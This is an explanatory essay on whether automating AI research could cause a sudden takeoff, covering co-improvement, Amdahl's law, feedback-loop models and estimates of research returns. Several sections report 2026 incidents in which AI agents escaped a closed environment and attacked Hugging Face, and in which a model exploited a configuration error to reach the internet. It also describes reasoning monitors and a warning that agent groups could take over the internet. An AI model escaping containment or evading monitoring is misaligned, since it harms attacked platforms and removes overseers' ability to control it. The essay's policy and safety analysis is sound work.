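Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement is safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem and change course. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue that goal in a way that ignores what people need. AI partners could also help repair their own flaws. Weston and Foerster think jailbreaks work because models fail to detect the trick, so more capable models might resist them better. If AI became superhuman at the theory of machine learning, it might also help people prove that a system is safe.

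This is plausible, but again they offer no evidence for it. Having people take part in every step only helps if they understand what they are approving. A researcher who signs off a thousand AI-designed experiments a day has little influence over any of them. A model that resists jailbreaks better could also do more damage when a jailbreak succeeds.

Weston and Foerster still expect this approach, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, so co-improvement wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion. It would give people more opportunities to influence how one began, and perhaps better tools for doing so.

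### Co-improvement as a forecast

Under this forecast, people and AI will share the work of AI research for a long period, whether or not anybody planned it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described something close to this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that because engineers develop AI by doing many separate tasks, they could automate these one at a time. Many earlier accounts had instead imagined a single AI agent rewriting its own code. In Drexler's version, one AI service might search for better network designs while another wrote tests and a third checked the results. Better services would then help developers build the next ones.

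In Drexler's account, the feedback loop runs through a collection of tools and the people who use them. No single system has to improve itself, and people can go on choosing the goals. Drexler thought that this process could accelerate greatly and eventually provide services at a superintelligent level, without people having to hand control to an autonomous agent.

Drexler was right that automation would arrive piece by piece, with coding well ahead of the rest. But he expected many specialised services, and companies have instead built general models that can write code, analyse data and draft papers. A general model can take over a new task without anyone building a tool for it, so the last human tasks might disappear faster than his account suggests.

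Co-improvement fairly describes AI research in late 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But according to Scripps News, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. The forecast depends on how long humans and AI keep improving systems together and how much faster research becomes during that time.

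### What partial automation does to speed

Imagine a research project that takes people 100 days. AI can do a share *f* of the work, and does it *s* times as fast as they would. The human part still takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days, and the AI part takes 100 × *f*/*s* days. Dividing the original 100 days by the new total gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does half the work of a 100-day project ten times as fast as people would, people still need 50 days for their half and AI needs 5. The project takes 55 days, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run one step at a time.

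| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The work that humans still do holds progress back for a long time. If AI did half of a project instantly, the project would still go only twice as fast. Making the AI faster at that stage helps little, since going from ten times human speed to infinite speed raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 times to 2. When AI does 99% of the work, the same change raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 times to 100.

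This is also why AI can automate most of a task but speed up research only modestly. The share *f* is the fraction of people's working time that the automated work used to take. Suppose coding used to take a quarter of a researcher's time and AI now writes 80% of the code. Then *f* is 0.2, and research can go at most 1.25 times as fast, even if the AI writes its part instantly.

But a smooth rise in automation can still end in a steep rise in research speed. Suppose AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work every year and does its part instantly. After five years, research runs twice as fast as at the start. After nine years it runs ten times as fast, and less than 11 months later, when AI does 99% of the work, it runs a hundred times as fast. AI takes over tasks at the same rate throughout, but toward the end each task makes up a much larger part of the remaining work.

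The faster the AI works, the more steeply the speed-up rises in the final year. If the AI is ten times as fast as people, the speed-up rises from 5.3 to 10 that year, which is quick but hardly an explosion. Patel guessed that an automated researcher might do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. At that speed, the speed-up would rise from about 8.5 to 50 in the final year.

### When the assumptions fail

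The formula assumes that the project always consists of the same tasks, that people and AI take turns, and that nobody changes how they divide their effort. Real laboratories don't work like this, and some of the differences make the formula's result too high while others make it too low.

People and AI can often work at the same time. When AI does 90% of a 100-day project at ten times human speed, people need 10 days and AI needs 9. If they work fully in parallel, the project takes 10 days instead of 19, and the speed-up rises from 5.3 times to 10 times. Overlapping the work can at most double the speed, because the project still takes at least as long as its longer part, which is at least half of the combined time.

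Researchers can also change how they work. When coding is slow, it makes sense to think hard about which of ten ideas to try. If AI writes code almost instantly, they can try all ten and spend less time thinking, as long as there is enough compute for the experiments. Suppose a project used to need 50 days of coding and 50 days of human judgement. If coding becomes instant and the team then needs only 20 days of judgement, the project runs five times as fast, whereas the formula gives only a twofold speedup. A laboratory could also move its former programmers onto the remaining human tasks, which would help if those tasks are easy to share out.

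Automation also creates new work for people, because somebody has to check what the AI did. Suppose a person needs one day to check what used to be ten days' work. If AI instantly does 90% of a 100-day project, people still have 10 days of their own tasks and 9 days of checking, so the project goes 5.3 times as fast, instead of the 10 times it would without checking. Even if AI does everything, the checking takes 10 days, so as long as people keep doing it, research can't go more than ten times as fast.

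### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He compares production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. When machines take over some tasks, those tasks become cheap and plentiful, but output still depends on the tasks machines can't do. Suppose software makes up 2% of the economy and becomes free and unlimited. With *f* = 0.02 and an unlimited *s*, the formula gives an increase in output of only about 2%.

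Jones's argument fits the history of computers well. Computers have become millions of times more powerful since the mid-twentieth century, yet US income per person has kept growing at roughly 2% a year. He therefore expects weak links to limit AI's effect on growth for a long time, although growth could become very fast if machines eventually did every task.

It is less clear how much weak links protect against a sudden takeoff in AI research. A laboratory doesn't have to automate nursing or plumbing to automate its own work, so its chain of tasks is much shorter than the economy's. Its managers can also see where the delays are and have a strong reason to remove them. But the chain also includes computing power and experiments, and adding researchers, human or artificial, doesn't provide more chips. A single weak link can hold back progress for years, and progress can then speed up a great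 deal when somebody fixes it. Jones's argument is therefore stronger evidence for modest early effects than for modest later ones.

### Would competition push people out?

The main objection to co-improvement is that companies won't keep people in the research once people start to slow it down. In the checking example, a company that checks everything can go at most ten times as fast as before, while a rival that checks half as much can go up to twenty times as fast. People could be removed from AI research without anyone deciding to remove them altogether, if each team drops the review that takes the most time and then does so again a few months later.

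Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that Weston and Foerster's goal of co-improvement was sensible but might be hard to achieve. He thought that researchers who could see automated AI research coming were describing how much saner things would be if people stayed involved. He asked whether they were just "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" and answered, "Perhaps". Clark didn't say what would prevent that world, but competition is the obvious candidate, and Anthropic is one of the main competitors.

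The objection is strong, but human supervision can also save time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks afterwards, and for another 11 days after a second incident in September. Together, the stops lasted about 7% of a year. If closer supervision could have prevented both incidents, it would have saved time overall even if it had slowed that training by a few per cent. A company that removes people too early might therefore fall behind one that keeps them.

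However, this gives companies a reason to want cheap supervision, which could be very different from collaboration. After the July attack, OpenAI began building a system that monitors its models' reasoning and alerts people within 30 minutes if something looks suspicious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that the system needs 20% more computing power, so OpenAI was willing to spend a good deal on safety. But a person who waits for an alert isn't doing the research, and wouldn't learn much from it in the way Weston and Foerster hope.

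### The pauses of 2026

Even if competition tends to push people out, companies and governments might agree to hold back. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them, but according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that promise in February 2026. In its revised policy, the company raised the problem of one developer pausing alone. A company that pauses gives up part of its lead, and the rest of the industry may not slow down.

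In July, employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, Fortune reports. They wanted slowing down to be possible later, with support from an outside body.

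Some pauses happened anyway. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used its two-week halt to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more closely and strengthen its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but waited longer to resume some of the largest training runs for Astra, its most advanced model. Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI was also worried about how good the model might be at hacking. The company says it restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

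In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had separately found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The company said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

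On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, though no particular incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

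These cases show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks while its rivals continue. They are much weaker evidence that companies could keep takeoff gradual. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended when the company decided that its own fixes were good enough, and none of the companies stopped because AI was doing too much of the research.

The delays are also small compared with the acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole company had stopped work for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still have made almost 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year.

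### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei had called for a more deliberate slowdown in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. He also sees the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, since a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

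His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

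Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it to improve alignment. This is a good answer to Smith's complaint that slowing down merely postpones an explosion, provided that the companies spend the time on safety.

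The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), more specifically proposes that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a future law.

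A waiting period works like a human task that nobody can automate. If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8% longer and a 90-day wait makes it about 50% longer. These percentages grow as research speeds up. Even if all the other work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year that each help build the next, and a 14-day wait would allow about 26.

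That makes a long waiting period one of the few proposals that would directly limit a sudden takeoff. But older models could continue to do research during the wait, and a company could make each new generation a bigger step. Officials would also have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier. And unless people used the 90 days to study the new model, the wait would not keep them involved and would add little safety.

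OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Such a limit concerns where development should stop, so a company could respect it and still approach it very quickly.

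### Who opposes slowing down?

Two of the governments whose support Amodei needs reacted badly to his September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

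He thinks those restrictions make it safe to slow down because they help preserve the American lead. That may be true, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach, because China has less reason to accept a slower pace if the slowdown is meant to keep it behind. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though that doesn't commit either of them to a particular pace.

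Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but thought companies were more likely to withhold new abilities from the public than to stop developing them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not prevent a sudden takeoff, since a model can help to build its successor without being released, and it could make the takeoff more surprising to everybody outside the laboratory.

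Other critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, objected that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a new model will be dangerous. An approval process might then let companies continue as before with official backing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive regulation.

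Some also doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the second essay but pointed out that the only federal bill the company had supported contained almost none of it. Outside evaluators were supposed to make such promises easier to check, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let them in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious weakness because an agreement to go slower can hold only if each company trusts that the others are keeping to it.

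In the United States, AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, since their leaders have called for a bill. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.

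## When does AI research speed itself up?

AI progress speeds itself up if each improvement helps research more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that other technologies have had feedback loops too. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, yet the chip industry has needed more and more engineers to keep up its pace. In AI, better systems amount to more and faster researchers, who then build better systems. Economists have a model that shows how strong such a loop must be for progress to speed up.

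### Research without AI

Charles Jones, the economist who compares production to a chain, published the model in 1995. In it, the number of new ideas depends on how many people are looking for them and on how many ideas people have already found. Past discoveries can help, by providing better tools, or get in the way, because the easy discoveries are gone. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI by treating new ideas as improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The usual form of the model is:

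improvement per month = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the current level of efficiency, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

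Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. When efficiency doubles, the improvement per month rises by 41%. But it would have to rise by 100% for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate, so the growth rate falls by 29%. In general, growth slows unless a 1% rise in efficiency raises the monthly improvement by at least 1%. Economists call the size of this response an elasticity, so the threshold is an elasticity of one.

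Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. These industries have kept growing by putting more and more effort into research. Jones thought technology had helped supply this effort by allowing the population to grow. But it takes a couple of decades to raise and train a human researcher, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has a free chip.

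### Adding AI researchers

With AI in the model, past progress affects research in two ways. It still affects it directly, as in Jones's original version. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this second route the core feedback loop. To get its strength, they multiply the effect of efficiency on capability by the effect of capability on research. For now they hold the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. Progress then accelerates if

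*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of a 1% rise in efficiency on the monthly improvement, *b* is its effect on capability, and *c* is the effect of a 1% rise in capability on the monthly improvement, all in per cent. The left-hand side is the total elasticity.

For illustration, let *a* be 0.5, *b* be 2 and *c* be 0.15. The core loop contributes 0.3, the total is 0.8, and growth slows down. If AI then takes on more of the research and *c* rises to 0.35, the loop contributes 0.7, the total rises to 1.2, and growth accelerates, even though ideas are still getting harder to find at the same rate.

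The loop is easiest to see when AI does all the research. Suppose doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.7, twice as many researchers find 62% more improvements. Together with the direct effect of 41%, this multiplies the monthly improvement by 2.3, which is more than the required 2. Progress then accelerates when λ is greater than β. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this version counts additional AI researchers but not smarter ones, so it may understate how fast progress could go.

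### Three kinds of growth

The effect of the total elasticity becomes clear over several doublings. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months and the total elasticity then stays constant.

| Total elasticity | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |
| 1.0 | Same length | 4 months | 40 months |
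| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 2.9 months | 34 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |

Below one, progress gradually slows, though even at 0.8, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in under seven years. At one, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. Above one, the acceleration sustains itself. At 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 31 months, though no real system could follow the model that far.

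A loop just above the threshold looks gradual for a long time. At an elasticity of 1.05, the first three doublings take 11.6 months, only 12 days less than under ordinary exponential growth. Measurements of AI progress are far too rough to detect that difference. The model's limit would be almost ten years away, which leaves plenty of time for something else to change the elasticity. So someone who is certain that AI research has begun to accelerate itself could still reasonably expect a gradual takeoff.

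### Speed-up is not the same as acceleration

Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from confusing a faster pace with a pace that keeps getting faster. Suppose the total elasticity is 0.8 and a new coding tool doubles the speed of research once. The first doubling of efficiency takes two months instead of four, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the sixth takes four months. Research remains twice as fast as it would have been without the tool, but the tool does not make progress accelerate.

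When a laboratory reports that AI has doubled the speed of its research, people who expect gradual growth and people who expect a sudden takeoff can both accept the figure and still disagree about what comes next. That depends on whether the next improvement in AI will speed up research again, and by enough to outweigh the harder problems that remain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the initial speed-up from fully automating AI research separately from the returns to the research that follows. They also consider how close AI software already is to its fundamental limits, since even a strong feedback loop stops when it reaches them.

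A one-time speed-up can be more sudden than a self-sustaining acceleration. If research became ten times as fast at a total elasticity of 0.8, the ten doublings would take about eight months. With no initial speed-up and a total elasticity of 1.05, they would take 34 months. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion. Such a speed-up would count as a sudden takeoff even if the total elasticity never rose above one.

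### Spurts and narrow progress

The total elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant. It may fall if computing power, data or human judgement runs short. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", in which an acceleration ends for a different reason. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two parts each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency would only double even if that part came to need no computing power at all. Some parts are also close to their natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its efficiency.

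AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as much at other things. The core loop needs only the skills that help to find better algorithms, and many of those are easy to practise because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A laboratory's algorithms could then improve very quickly while most of the economy was little affected. But the gap might not last, since a narrow system could discover a more general way of learning.

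### The economic loop

So far we have assumed that the amount of computing power is fixed. But better AI earns money, which buys more chips to train the next model, run experiments and operate AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within individual companies, and that it could happen across the whole economy if AI raised output enough. Part of this loop works even if people do all the research. A company can sell a better model, buy more chips with the revenue and train a still better one. It is therefore important to identify what caused an acceleration.

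*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the economic loop to a model in which progress in one research field makes other fields more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would help software researchers. Growth becomes explosive if all these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. So the software loop could contribute to an explosion even if it is too weak to cause one on its own.

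Davidson and colleagues simulate what happens when software research is fully automated but only 5% of research in other fields is. Their model reaches infinite output within six years. The simulation is simple and based on recent trends in AI, so the date deserves little weight, but the result suggests that other fields don't need much automation to make a difference. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

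The economic loop is slower mainly because it depends on sales and construction. A better algorithm can run on existing chips the same day, but to turn a better model into more computing power, a company has to sell it, order chips, build a data centre and connect it to a power supply. Investors can shorten this process by paying in advance, and they already finance most of what AI laboratories spend, but data centres still take time to build. Expanding chip production also requires new factories, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

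The delay means gains build on each other less often. If a software loop takes four months and improves AI by 10% each time, it improves AI by 77% over two years. If an economic loop has the same 10% gain but takes two years, the improvement over that period is only 10%.

The slower loops may nevertheless be more likely to sustain an acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of doing so by itself, compared with about 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% for the one in which AI helps to produce more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because a second chip factory can produce as much as the first, while a second year of research has to find ideas that the first year missed. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, also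 conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating research might not. An acceleration that depended on factories would be easier to see coming than one that depended on software.

### How long does each round take?

All these equations treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement fed back into research immediately. Ord objects that real feedback loops run in rounds, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it largely determines how explosive growth can become.

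Suppose each round takes six months and squares efficiency, so that it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. In a continuous model with comparable returns, efficiency would reach infinity on a particular date. In Ord's model it never does, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Efficiency can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round took six months and each later round took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit into a year. But if the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

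If infinitely many rounds do fit, the improvement in each can be small. A fixed amount per round is enough, and so are shrinking amounts if their sum has no upper limit. Ord proves that these two conditions, on the length of the rounds and on the total improvement, are necessary and sufficient in his model, so a huge improvement per round can't make up for rounds that stay too long.

This leaves a large range of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord's example is a measure of AI that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. This measure never becomes infinite, though earlier models might suggest that it would on some date. It would still grow more than three hundredfold in the first year, so Ord's result is no reason to expect a gradual takeoff, as he says himself.

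Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that organises its own work, but they cover so little of AI research that they would soon run out of improvements. Designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. If generation times have a minimum, he finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start at its human pace, accelerate as AI shortens each generation, and settle into a much faster exponential when generations can't get any shorter. It would then level off as AI approaches some limit.

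Suppose each round improves AI by 50% and automation cuts a round from six months to one. AI would go from improving about 2.3-fold a year to about 130-fold a year, and then stay at that rate. Whether this looks gradual or sudden depends on how quickly the rounds shorten and how short they can get. A mandatory wait before a new model can do research, like the one Anthropic has adopted, would raise that minimum. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

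He also argues that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will continue to infinity, because a total elasticity that is above one today may later fall below one, or vice versa. This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, whose condition only describes whether progress is accelerating at a given moment. Their question seems more useful here, since hardly anyone expects infinite growth and a few years of acceleration could be enough for a sudden takeoff. More importantly, Ord shows that researchers should measure how long each round takes, as well as how much it improves AI.

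The choice of capability measure matters too. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, could in principle go to infinity without AI becoming infinitely capable. A model that stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses could complete tasks of that kind at any length, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

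### Two things have to improve at once

Jones's model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do at all.

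He then separates two kinds of progress that the simpler model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, and it also includes doing a task better. He holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed and assumes that plentiful work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

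If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much research can speed up, as in Amdahl's law. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, that law limits the speed-up to ten times. Tadepalli's central assumption is that some tasks can partly substitute for others, which raises the maximum to about 370 times, but the speed-up is still limited until AI learns to do more of the tasks.

If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the supply of AI labour eventually limits research. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 3,000 could never do more research than 4,000 people, however many tasks AI learned. In Tadepalli's model, the laboratory reaches this maximum when AI can do three quarters of the tasks. Learning the rest adds nothing until AI also becomes more efficient.

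An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and the slower one determines the long-run pace. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must be above one for an explosion. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research workforce at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over longer tasks, and gets a return of 3.45.

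The capability estimate depends on Tadepalli's bold assumption that the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests represent how AI researchers spend their time. Tadepalli concludes from this that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. But METR chose tasks that it could time and score, so long and poorly defined projects may make up a much larger share of real research than of the tests. If so, AI would take over the remaining work more slowly.

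Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli gives a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. He drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the model's inputs, and both returns were above one in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model leaves out experiment compute, which could make it too favourable to an explosion. On the other hand, it never allows AI to do every research task, and it counts better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency. Its equations are continuous, so it ignores Ord's generation time.

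Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the combinations, and Tadepalli suggests that governments could prevent an explosion by limiting it. At his central estimate, they would have to lower the return by only about 6%. But if the true return were 2, which is well within his range, they would have to halve it. They would also hold back improvements that make AI cheaper for everyone.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the least certain input, with published estimates differing by a factor of ten. None of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

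## How strong is the feedback loop today?

Efficiency growth, Tadepalli's least certain input, also matters in every other attempt to quantify the feedback loop. The simplest attempts are based on how much progress extra research has produced. If algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.2 times while research effort doubles once, the return to research is 1.2. If the return is above one, research done entirely by AI would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, at least in the simple model where doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

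People still do much of the work today, so a return above one doesn't show that the loop already sustains itself. Whether it does also depends on how much each better model helps the people who build the next one, and there is far less evidence about this.

### What has extra research achieved so far?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, got a return of 0.83 from computer chess. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, instead compared how quickly efficiency doubles in several fields with how quickly research inputs grow. They gave a range of 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made separate estimates for computer vision (software that interprets images) and language models. Tadepalli puts these figures next to his own and one by Davidson and Houlden:

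| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

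Most of the central values are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above one. Language models are the most relevant field here, so that result deserves more weight than the chess result. Still, the table is much stronger evidence that the return is near one than that it is above or below it.

The estimated return depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only the people working at the leading laboratories, but those laboratories have also bought many more chips for experiments. If he counted the chips as well, effort would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and his estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. He also cites growth of only about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, and using that figure would raise the estimate above 4. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories seem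 the better choice, but they include people who do no research. If a company hires salespeople faster than researchers, its research effort grows more slowly than its headcount, and the true return is higher than the estimate.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from extra computing power and attribute the rest to better methods. This has become harder since 2024 because there is little reliable information on how much computing power went into recent models.

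Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold yearly growth for pretraining, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly growth for the whole process of making a model. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, these estimates imply returns of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Fully automated research would be anywhere from exactly at the threshold to far above it, depending on which estimate is right.

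Even the threefold figure is approximate. It comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. Using 2.7 instead of 3 lowers the return from 1 to 0.9.

Another problem is that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If a laboratory had a fixed number of chips and could make only scale-independent improvements, the return would be about 0.1 and the loop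 would be far too weak.

But companies may have found mainly improvements that help large training runs because they were looking for those. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that only help small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for other kinds of improvements. The 2.6-fold figure therefore probably understates what they could achieve with fixed computing power, though nobody knows by how much.

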